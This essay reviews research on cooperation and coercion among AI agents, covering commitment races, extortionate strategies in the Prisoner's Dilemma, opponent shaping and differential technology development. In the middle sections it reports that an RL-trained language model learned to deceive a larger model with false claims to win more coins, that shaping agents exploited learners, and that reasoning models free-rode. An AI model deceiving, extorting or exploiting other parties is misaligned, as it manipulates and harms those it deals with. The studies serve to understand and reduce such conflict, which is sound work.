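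### Would capable agents avoid the race?

People can handle binding demands well. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants divided 12 euros. One proposed a split, and the other could accept or refuse it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first lock in a minimum share at the same time, with no way to back down.

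Both sides in this game mostly committed to about half, and in the later rounds almost no deals failed. Without commitments, failures remained common. A self-interested proposer would have had no reason to commit, because it could wait and claim whatever the responder left, and the responder should then have held out for 10 euros. The participants seem to have shared an idea of fairness that made their demands compatible, and the even split was easy to identify.

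AI systems may not share such an idea. Kokotajlo also lists several ways their situation could be more dangerous than ours. They may be able to make drastic, permanent commitments by changing their code, and others may find those commitments easier to believe. Some may be hard to retaliate against. They may also care less about their reputation, especially if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents that would exploit a sign of weakness.

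Kokotajlo argues that even highly capable agents may not see the danger and wait, because the incentive to commit early affects them before they have become wise enough to resist it. An AI system could be powerful enough to do great damage and still be a poor judge of commitments.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is little time pressure. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) On this view, an agent can keep its freedom to commit by not finding out what the other has committed to, and can think for as long as it needs. It can also choose a commitment that does less damage if the demands overlap slightly.

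In the post's example, each side claims 51% of a pie and leaves the other 49%. Each commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of 2 points wastes 6 points instead of the whole pie. But the protection weakens quickly as the overlap grows. Under the same rule, two claims of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two claims of two-thirds would leave nothing.

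The author became less confident within days. An agent may be unable to avoid imagining a rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. An agent that otherwise refuses to yield may also do better by giving in to rivals that committed before they could have known about this exception. But if agents make the exception, rushing to commit may be advantageous after all. The idea for limiting the damage from small overlaps still holds despite this objection.

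### Conditional commitments and decision theory

Each agent could make a conditional commitment, promising to lower its demand if it discovers that the other's is incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent known to back down in this way invites the other to demand more. Suppose two agents that are both willing to back down split the 100 equally. An agent that firmly demands 60 gets it from one that backs down, so each is tempted to stay firm. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each is firm one time in five, so bargaining still fails one time in 25, an improvement on one in nine.

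DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains why conditional commitments work better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in bargaining. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma want the same change, whereas bargainers disagree about which deal to make. Becoming better at carrying out agreements doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Some people hope that sufficiently rational agents would all reason their way to compatible demands. The idea of an "updateless" agent, from decision theory, seems to help. Such an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. It has less need to rush to commit, because it can think first and then act on the commitment that a wiser version of its past self would have made.

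DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that never considered some impartial way to divide the prize. But an updateless agent still has a reason to ignore the other side's demand, because taking it into account would weaken its bargaining position. Two agents that ignore each other's demands are in effect choosing at the same time, as in the 60/40 game. In that game, an agent expects to gain by demanding 60 if it thinks the other is less than one-third likely to demand 60 too. If both put that chance at 20%, each expects an average of 48 from demanding 60, so both demand it and get nothing. Each made the best choice given its beliefs, though both would have preferred almost any deal.

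Agents that share a decision theory may still reach different answers. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts to approximate ideal reasoning. They may not learn a single best method from experience either, because how well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining. AI systems that have learned from different opponents may therefore favor different methods.

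Another proposal is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands often enough that making them brings no gain. An agent that considers 50 fair could accept a demand of 60 slightly less than five times in six, so that the other side averages just under 50. An opponent that adjusts its demand to this policy then has a reason to demand less. But to avoid exploitation, the fair agent refuses to adjust its own policy, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that the opponent won't reason the same way. If the opponent has already locked in 60, more than one deal in six will fail.

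DiGiovanni nevertheless expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he argues that we can't count on any decision theory to ensure this. The argument seems sound to me, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often bargaining would fail.

 The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make failed bargaining less destructive.

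### Two effects of transparency

Transparency can let a rival discover a commitment before it is final. Suppose a country needs ten months to build a machine that will enforce its demands automatically, and foreign inspectors notice the work after three. The rival then has seven months to offer a compromise or warn that it will build a machine of its own, and the first country can still stop during that time.

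But transparency also makes committing worthwhile. A driver in Chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. Suppose two agents would normally split 100 equally, and one of them can pay 5 to lock in a demand of 60. If the other agent can't see the commitment, it still insists on 50, so the first pays 5 and gets no deal. If it can see the commitment, it accepts 40, and the first ends up with 55.

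The balance between these effects depends on what rivals can see and when. They have time to respond if they can watch the preparations, but if they can verify only the finished commitment, they learn of it too late to prevent it. Remote attestation mostly provides this late verification, because it identifies a program that is already running.

Predicting another agent has similarly mixed effects. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovařík and colleagues on agents that can pay to simulate each other. Simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

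A union leader who expects an offer of $1.60 an hour may publicly insist on $2, so that accepting less would be humiliating. If the employer publicly insists on a lower wage, neither can easily retreat. Schelling observed that two parties who fear such a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret, which makes it harder for either to stake its reputation on a demand.

### Rigid commitments and chain reactions

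A single commitment can also do harm if the agent making it is wrong about the facts. The agent that committed to demanding 60 without checking for an alternative offer loses the whole deal one time in ten, although both sides would have gained from an equal split. A flexible agent could have lowered its demand after the first refusal.

Commitments to punish are especially sensitive to mistakes. Suppose two agents cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each has committed to defect forever if the other defects once. If a sensor falsely reports a defection in 1% of rounds, their cooperation has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds, even if neither ever chooses to defect. Punishing for only a few rounds would limit the damage but would also give each agent less reason to cooperate. A single false alarm in an automated nuclear system such as Perimeter could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

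Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Toddlers cannot bind themselves to carry out such threats, but an AI system that can rewrite its own code might be able to at a similarly immature stage. A later, wiser version would then still be bound by the threat.

Commitments can also trigger one another. The states in the National Popular Vote compact rely on this. But a mistake can spread through a network of agents in the same way. Suppose ten companies' agents trade with one another, and each has a 1% chance per month of wrongly concluding that a partner has cheated and cancelling its contracts. If they act independently, when one makes this mistake, the other nine usually keep trading. If each has also committed to cancelling whenever any other agent does, there is an almost 10% chance per month that a single error ends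 all the contracts.

The agents could instead commit to cancelling only after two others have done so independently. The chance that false alarms make the network collapse would then fall to about 0.4% per month or less. But the agents would respond more slowly to real cheating, because a cheater caught by only one partner could keep trading with the rest.

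## Why cooperative skills are hard to separate from general skill

An agent that cannot make binding commitments may still be able to predict what others will do, persuade them, punish them or influence what they learn. Each of these abilities helps an agent both cooperate with others and exploit them.

### Modelling what others believe and want

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task. A child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave. Someone else then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it.

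In the dispute over a prize worth 100, A would accept 20 if weak but hold out for 60 if strong, and B thought both equally likely. B offered 20, which led to war half the time. If B could read A accurately, it would offer 20 to a weak A and 60 to a strong one. This would prevent war and raise B's average payoff from 50 to 60 without making A worse off.

Now suppose B thinks A is 80% likely to be strong. Offering 20 would give B an average of 32, so B offers 60 instead, which avoids war and leaves it 40 without having to read A. The ability to read A, which prevents wars in the earlier case, would here only let B cut its offer to a weak A from 60 to 20 and keep the extra 40. The same ability would also help someone making threats find out what their target fears most and how much it would give up to avoid that.

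### Making others believe a message

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. An honest speaker and a liar both need to know what the listener will find convincing. Listeners offer little protection against lies, because most people are poor at detecting deception and tend to assume that others are telling the truth. Lies work because of this assumption, which also saves honest people a lot of time.

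*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game in which language models have to communicate to do well. Two players divide ten coins over several rounds. In each round, each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their claims. Both hands become public before the next round.

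If the players are honest and the one who values the coins more takes them all, they average 50 each per round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to maximise its own score against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began exploiting the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers had set to reason only briefly, went along with this. Nobody had told the small model to mislead its partner, but doing so raised its score.

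### Punishment

Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lasts only if defecting leads to something worse later, such as the other player's refusal to cooperate.

Groups need a penalty like this too. Suppose four agents have 10 units of money each, and whatever they pay into a common fund is doubled and shared equally. An agent gets back only 0.5 of each unit it pays in, so each does best to pay nothing. If everyone pays in all 10, each ends up with 20, but an agent that keeps its 10 while the others pay in all of theirs ends up with 25.

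Now suppose any agent can give up 1 to take 3 away from another. If the three contributors all punish the free-rider, its payoff drops from 25 to 16, less than it would have earned by contributing. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in its course that social norms rest on such punishment and cannot work among agents that can't punish.

But the three could also demand 6 from a fourth agent that has paid its full share, and threaten to make it lose 9 if it refuses. This would take no new ability, because only the condition for punishing has changed. Punishing costs each of them 1 in either case, so a reputation for carrying it out would make both the norm and the extortion more effective. Removing the ability to punish would stop the extortion but leave the agents no way to deter free-riding.

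### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It rewards cooperation and punishes defection, and over a long game it gets the same average payoff as its opponent. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that equally simple strategies can enforce an unequal split.

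Suppose Row remembers only the last round and cooperates with the probabilities in the second column below. The third column is that probability minus Row's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The last column is (Row's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Column's payoff − 1), where 1 is the payoff from mutual defection.

| Last round | Row's chance of cooperating next | Change | Row's excess minus three times Column's |
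|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only Row cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Column cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Every number in the "Change" column is 1/26 of the number to its right. Over a long game, Row's shifts towards and away from cooperation cancel out, so the "Change" column averages zero and the last column must too. Row's average gain over mutual defection is therefore three times Column's, whatever Column does.

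| Column's behaviour | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Column does best by always cooperating, even though Row then defects in four rounds out of every eleven. A longer memory would not help Column. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers, to zero.

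Row can choose a factor other than three. A factor of one, which treats both players equally, gives a family of strategies that includes tit-for-tat. Reciprocity and extortion therefore need the same memory and the same ability to respond to the last move, and differ only in the four probabilities. As the factor grows, Row's best possible average rises toward a limit of 4.33 and Column's falls toward 1, where Column no longer has any reason to cooperate.

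Press and Dyson simulated a Column that kept making small changes that raised its own score, without considering why Row behaved as it did. Against an extortion factor of five, Column ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs they show, giving Row 3.94 and itself 1.59. A Column with theory of mind could recognise the extortion and defect until Row offered better terms. This works only if Row is paying attention. If Row has left its strategy running unattended, Column's resistance just reduces both payoffs, as when a target refuses a binding demand.

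Two players who both use the strategy above get only 1 each, because each can gain three times as much as the other only if both gain nothing. Tit-for-tat also ends up with 1 against it. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the end result of evolution but can help cooperation get started. A cooperator gets 0 in a population of defectors but 1.91 against an extortioner.

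### Shaping how others learn

A learner that does more of whatever has earned it more will learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, because steady cooperation earns it 3 and steady defection earns it 1. It will also learn to cooperate with the extortioner, because 1.91 is more than 1. An agent that anticipates this can choose its behaviour to influence what the learner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The agent can use this to establish mutual cooperation or to exploit the learner.

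Early learning agents treated one another as fixed parts of their surroundings and ended up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. When a LOLA agent updates itself, it accounts for how its behaviour will change its opponent's next learning step. Two such agents learned tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires a model of how its opponent learns, and it accounts for only one learning step ahead.

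Model-free opponent shaping, introduced in 2022, avoids both limits by learning through trial and error. The opponent updates after every game, while the shaper updates only after a series of games. The shaper is therefore rewarded for behaviour that changes the opponent in ways that benefit the shaper later.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this method to language models, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for both players. The learner updated after every 20 rounds and the shaper after every 100. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

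| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner ended up with a payoff much lower than the 1 it could have had by always defecting. The shaper began training with a high rate of cooperation and cut it sharply. It then held the rate steady for a time, which kept the learner cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly.

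In Stag Hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares, but with a shaper both players learned to hunt stag. In the last game in the table, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. It then taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. Its score is so high because the new payoffs reward that outcome most. The algorithm was the same in every game, so whether the learner benefited depended on what the shaper gained from each outcome.

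Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but the shaper would then do best to cooperate whatever the learner did, and the learner would do best to defect. The experiments don't show how shaping works between larger models or in conversation, since the players could only choose between two moves.

### Cooperation that develops through extortion

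In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that extortion can be a stage in learning to cooperate. They trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next in a series of moves and rewards, on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without knowing which kind of opponent it faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

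To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process in steps. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and adapt to it. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

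When the researchers left out the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect. Training against varied opponents made cooperation possible, but it also led the agents to exploit some of those opponents, because the best response to a fixed strategy that always cooperates is to defect.

Piche and colleagues trained a language model with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that changes how much credit each action gets in training. When the agent has recently done better than expected, the method gives extra credit to actions that help the other player. When the agent has done worse, the method reduces the credit for those actions. This teaches the agent to return good treatment and to stop cooperating with a player that exploits it.

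They compared the resulting agents with two other kinds trained on the coin game. "Selfish" agents learned from their own scores, and "generous" agents learned from the two players' combined score.

| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous and generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
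| Advantage Alignment and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The generous agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other but had no defence against selfish ones. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated somewhat less with each other but were protected against selfish agents, and they also scored higher than the generous agents they played. The difference in scores is small compared with the variation between training runs, but in a similar game without messages, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 and a player that always cooperated averaged 103. When the researchers trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it could not gain by exploiting its opponent.

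### Do the two uses share components?

People who call cooperative and coercive skills inseparable may mean that the skills share components, that training for one use also teaches the other, or that both improve as an agent gets better at reasoning in general. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, typing and playing the piano both use the fingers, but typing lessons do not teach piano.

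The evidence for shared components is strong. Tit-for-tat and extortion come from one mathematical family, and a single shaping algorithm produced both exploitation and cooperation. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) suggests that some components are more general still. It examines how models solve false-belief tasks, mainly in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One group of components in the middle layers tracked whether a representation, such as a person's belief, differed from the current state of the world. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer. The same pattern appeared when the question was about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no other mind. Disabling these components to prevent deception might therefore also damage a model's ability to notice that a photograph is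 out of date.

Deception can also draw on a model of the listener. In experiments on two families of AI models, Shkolnikov (2026), *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found that changing what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for deceiving it. But Shkolnikov also found that models could appear deceptive without the mechanism that seemed to explain their behaviour, so an exploitative result doesn't prove that a model used theory of mind.

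### Does training for one use teach the other?

The most direct evidence comes from *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), a study of three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. After researchers taught them about what other people think and know, the children began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. Children who instead learned about physical concepts were significantly less inclined to lie.

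The same kind of training can also encourage kinder lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked with 66 children aged nine and ten who had not told a polite lie when they received a disappointing gift. About half attended four weekly sessions on stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, bluffing and jokes. Two weeks after the sessions ended, these children were more likely than the others to tell such a lie, but the difference disappeared after six months. Gao and colleagues also cite an analysis of earlier studies that found weak links, of about equal strength, between theory of mind and both lies that help others and lies that harm them.

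Some parts of theory of mind may matter more for lying than others. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 young children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people want different things, and that they know only what they have had a chance to learn, predicted how children's lying developed, but understanding false beliefs did not. This suggests that training could leave out some of the skills liars need, but an agent that could not tell what others want would be bad at finding deals.

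The experiment by Weis and colleagues supports the link in AI agents, since their agents came to cooperate by learning to extort. Cooperation does not always develop this way, as the generous agents of Piche and colleagues show, although those agents were easy to exploit.

Dafoe and colleagues give another reason to expect the skills to develop together. They argue that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, and that it plausibly drove the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to bodies. Competition is an effective way to build skill because the task keeps getting slightly harder as rivals improve. A group that cooperates better internally is more likely to win, but its members also learn how to defeat outsiders, so it may be hard to train cooperation this way without also training coercion.

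Tonini and Galke (2025) tested part of this idea in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. Six copies of a model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas as individuals, as two teams that played only against each other, or as two teams whose members also played among themselves. The table shows how often the copies cooperated in each setup.

| Model | Individuals | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
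|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most when rivalry was combined with games between teammates, and most of the increase came from those games. This is weaker support than it seems, because teammates hardly faced a dilemma. The researchers told them to maximise their team's score, and two teammates together earn 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. The researchers also changed only the models' instructions, not their weights, so the models did not learn new skills.

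*The Energy Society* (2026) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which pressure to survive made models compete too much in debates and do worse at the task. It also describes a simulated society in which similar pressure led to more cooperation. None of these experiments measured whether agents that had learned to cooperate through group rivalry also became better at coercion, which we would expect if Dafoe and colleagues are right.

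### Do both rise with general reasoning ability?

Older models offer some evidence that the ability to deceive improves with general ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while an earlier GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In Hoodwinked, a game in which players try to identify a killer among them, GPT-4 escaped detection as the killer more often than smaller models did. But it is unclear whether size, memorised data or training methods explain the difference.

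A Cooperative AI Foundation staff member argues in *Cooperative AI* that developers outside the field are already advancing the abilities that serve both cooperation and manipulation. This fits the idea that general progress improves both. But the small model that exploited GPT-OSS-120B shows that targeted training can matter more than size, at least when the larger model does little reasoning.

Better reasoning also doesn't reliably make agents choose to cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in games like the one with the common fund. In *SODE* (2026), by contrast, instructions to think about the long term made a reasoning model cooperate more and for longer. The effect was weaker and less consistent in a model not trained to reason. In Tonini and Galke's experiment, the most cooperative model had the poorest understanding of the game.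 These results concern propensity, meaning what a system tends to do. An agent that reasons well enough to see the value of lasting cooperation can also see when it could defect without being punished.

### Can some skills be trained apart?

Training can produce cooperative behaviour without exploitative behaviour. A player that always uses tit-for-tat never exploits anyone for long. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes more elaborate strategies, called friendly rivals, which cooperate with copies of themselves and never do worse than their opponent in the long run. That guarantee protects the player using the strategy, but does not by itself prevent the player from doing better than a weak opponent.

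A reader who replied to the *Cooperative AI* post suggested that the AI best at building trust probably cannot also be the best at lying, just as a role-playing game character has a limited number of points to divide among its traits. That may be true of an agent's habits, but an agent that habitually tells the truth may still be able to lie well if its owner tells it to, and a little further training might change its habits.

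Dafoe and colleagues suggest that cheap talk may favour cooperation, because a listener can ignore messages if heeding them leaves it worse off. GPT-OSS-120B kept heeding messages that left it worse off, so this protection depends on the listener noticing the harm. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points instead to tools that help honest speakers more than liars, such as hardware that can verify observations. These tools make a message believable without making the speaker more persuasive.

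To show that a cooperative skill can be trained separately, an experiment would have to improve cooperation without improving the ability to exploit, while general capability stayed the same. Researchers could train one copy of a model on cooperative tasks and another on equally demanding tasks that involve no other agents, like the three-year-olds' lessons on physical concepts. They would then test both copies with unfamiliar partners, instructing them once to cooperate and once to take as much as possible. The invented scores below show how they could interpret the results.

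| Result | Cooperation | Exploitation when told to exploit | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on non-social tasks | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Cooperative training, if the skills separate | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Cooperative training, if it also teaches exploitation | 70 | 45 | 70 |
| Cooperative training, if the model simply became more capable | 70 | 45 | 80 |

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) offers a model for part of this design because it tests signalling under both cooperative and competitive conditions. In one competitive trial, an agent had to steer a participant away from a box containing treasure. It stood near that box looking unhappy, and the participant came to favour the other one. The agent could have used the same understanding of facial expressions to help the participant find the treasure.

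Instructing a model may not reveal everything it can do, so the researchers should also train both copies to exploit others and see whether the cooperative one learns faster. Piche and colleagues come closest to such a test, but they measured how their cooperative agents behaved, not how well those agents could exploit others.

It also takes a lot of data to show that exploitation has not increased. If each copy succeeds in exploiting its partner about 30% of the time, a difference of 10 percentage points can go undetected in 100 games per copy, while 2,000 games would reduce the margin of error to about 3 points. More games cannot make up for too few training runs, because the same method can produce different agents in different runs. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy behaviour, which is consistent with a true failure rate between about 3% and 65%.

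## Differential progress: what it asks for and whether it is needed

Training an agent to cooperate may also make it better at coercion, but the two abilities need not improve at the same speed. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He called this general strategy differential technological development, which was its first name. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because many independent powers could develop it and no ban would be fully effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but if the danger is a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild, a single violation could end humanity. People have more influence over how fast technologies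 arrive, and perhaps over their order.

He considered developments neutral for security if they help attackers and defenders equally, unless they come from countries "we identify as responsible", which would then gain an advantage over their enemies. Many cooperative abilities, including commitment, look neutral in this sense.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the strategy from technologies to ideas. Under what they called "differential intellectual progress", work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* takes up this idea. The extended strategy suits cooperative AI better than the original, since much of the field's output is theorems and training methods.

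*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the strategy for governments and funders. Its model is low-emission energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. The paper distinguishes four categories of technology. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, applies these categories to AI agents that bargain.

| Category | What it does | Example | Possible counterpart in bargaining |
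|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes creeping harm or could cause a catastrophe | Pathogens altered to spread more easily | Software that makes threats binding |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a coal plant | Training that stops an agent from making threats |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the technology behind it | Vaccines | A way for targets to prove that they will not pay |
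| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | A commitment device that cannot enforce threats |

The strategy requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that the strategy can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the strategy but kept these conclusions.

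### Why timing is hard to influence

Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on the 2022 paper he co-wrote, reviews past attempts to hold technologies back. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the ban. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because they need rare materials and specialised plants. Human cloning has stayed rare because hardly anyone wants it. But in the 1990s the United States failed to contain advanced encryption, because code crosses borders easily. Negotiating skill in software is more like encryption than nuclear weapons, and many companies want it.

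People who would want to change a technology's course are also rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Sandberg takes this problem from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology.

Slowing only some developers can backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race in which a follower catches up with the leader through its own research and ideas that leak from the leader. In the model, rules that slow only the leader can raise global risk by letting the follower draw level. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would delay that point by only 1.3 months, but would still lower the risk by 4.8 percentage points.

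Speeding up the protective technology avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers resist funding cuts but readily follow new money. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought a technology forward by perhaps a decade or more, but Sandberg calls them bad examples because they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better example. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time total sales have doubled, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of what it was. This route depends on buyers, however, and a tool that mainly protects other people from its owner's agent may have few.

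Sandberg expects the strategy to work best when a protective technology acts directly on a known problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to foresee. Predicting what others want and keeping promises are among the most general-purpose abilities.

### What the Foundation wants to advance

The Cooperative AI Foundation defines differential progress on cooperative intelligence as significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. It counts a capability as cooperative here only if it raises social welfare "in a wide range of environments". Dual-use capabilities also help an agent deceive, manipulate or disempower others, so they may not reliably raise welfare. Because the definition compares rates of progress, a project could qualify even if it advanced a dual-use ability somewhat, as long as it advanced cooperative ones more.

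The case for supporting such projects rests on five premises:

1. Some abilities favour cooperation over coercion.
2. Researchers can identify these abilities in advance.
3. They can advance these abilities without advancing the rest equally.
4. The order in which abilities arrive matters.
5. The work would not happen anyway.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of holding for a given project, all five would hold about a third of the time. Those odds are good enough for a project that needs few resources and has no effect if a premise fails, but not for one that would help extortionists if a premise fails.

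### Do some abilities favour cooperation, and can anyone tell which?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's own teaching material undermines the first premise. According to this material, essentially every ability that gives an agent influence over others can increase safety or risk, depending on the circumstances, so perhaps no ability favours cooperation.

But an ability can favour cooperation overall and still be useful for coercion. Suppose an ability subtracts 30 from total welfare in settings where someone uses it for extortion and adds 10 in all others. If extortion happens in 10% of settings, the average effect is a gain of 6. At 25% the average effect is zero, and above that the ability does net harm. So whether an ability favours cooperation depends partly on the laws and habits around it, and a government that made extortion rarer could turn a harmful ability into a beneficial one.

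Knowing in advance whether a technology will be protective is harder. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found that well-informed people often think it obvious whether a technology is defensive, but disagree about the answer. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looks defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines protect people, but an army that has a vaccine can more safely spread the disease. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help control other dangers, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now list superintelligence as a protective technology.

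Specialists make such mistakes too. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it. American engineers later drew on it to design the stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that foresight is useful even when it is unreliable. He thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one. Nielsen recommends re-evaluating each line of work regularly and using independent evaluators. Developers of AI agents can also replace some of the guesswork by testing the agents in simulated negotiations.

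None of this helps much with commitment in general. A commitment device is defined by its ability to bind its user, and we cannot predict from that alone whether people will use it for promises or for threats. We can more realistically predict the uses of narrower designs that restrict what an agent can bind itself to.

### Can they advance separately, and does the order matter?

Cooperation and extortion share many components, so advancing one will probably advance the other. But the strategy only requires the effect to be uneven. Suppose that software for making binding threats is 30 months away and a good defence against it is 36 months away. A research project brings the defence forward by 12 months, and its by-products bring the threats forward by 4. The defence now arrives first, after 24 months, and the threats arrive after 26. If the by-products had brought the threats forward by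 more than 6 months, the threats would still have arrived first.

Even in the successful case, the threats arrive 4 months earlier than they otherwise would. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that if safety depends only on the order in which technologies arrive, it makes no difference whether a dangerous technology is 5 or 50 years away, provided the protective one is equally likely to come first. But legislatures and courts also need time to prepare, and the earlier arrival gives them 4 months less.

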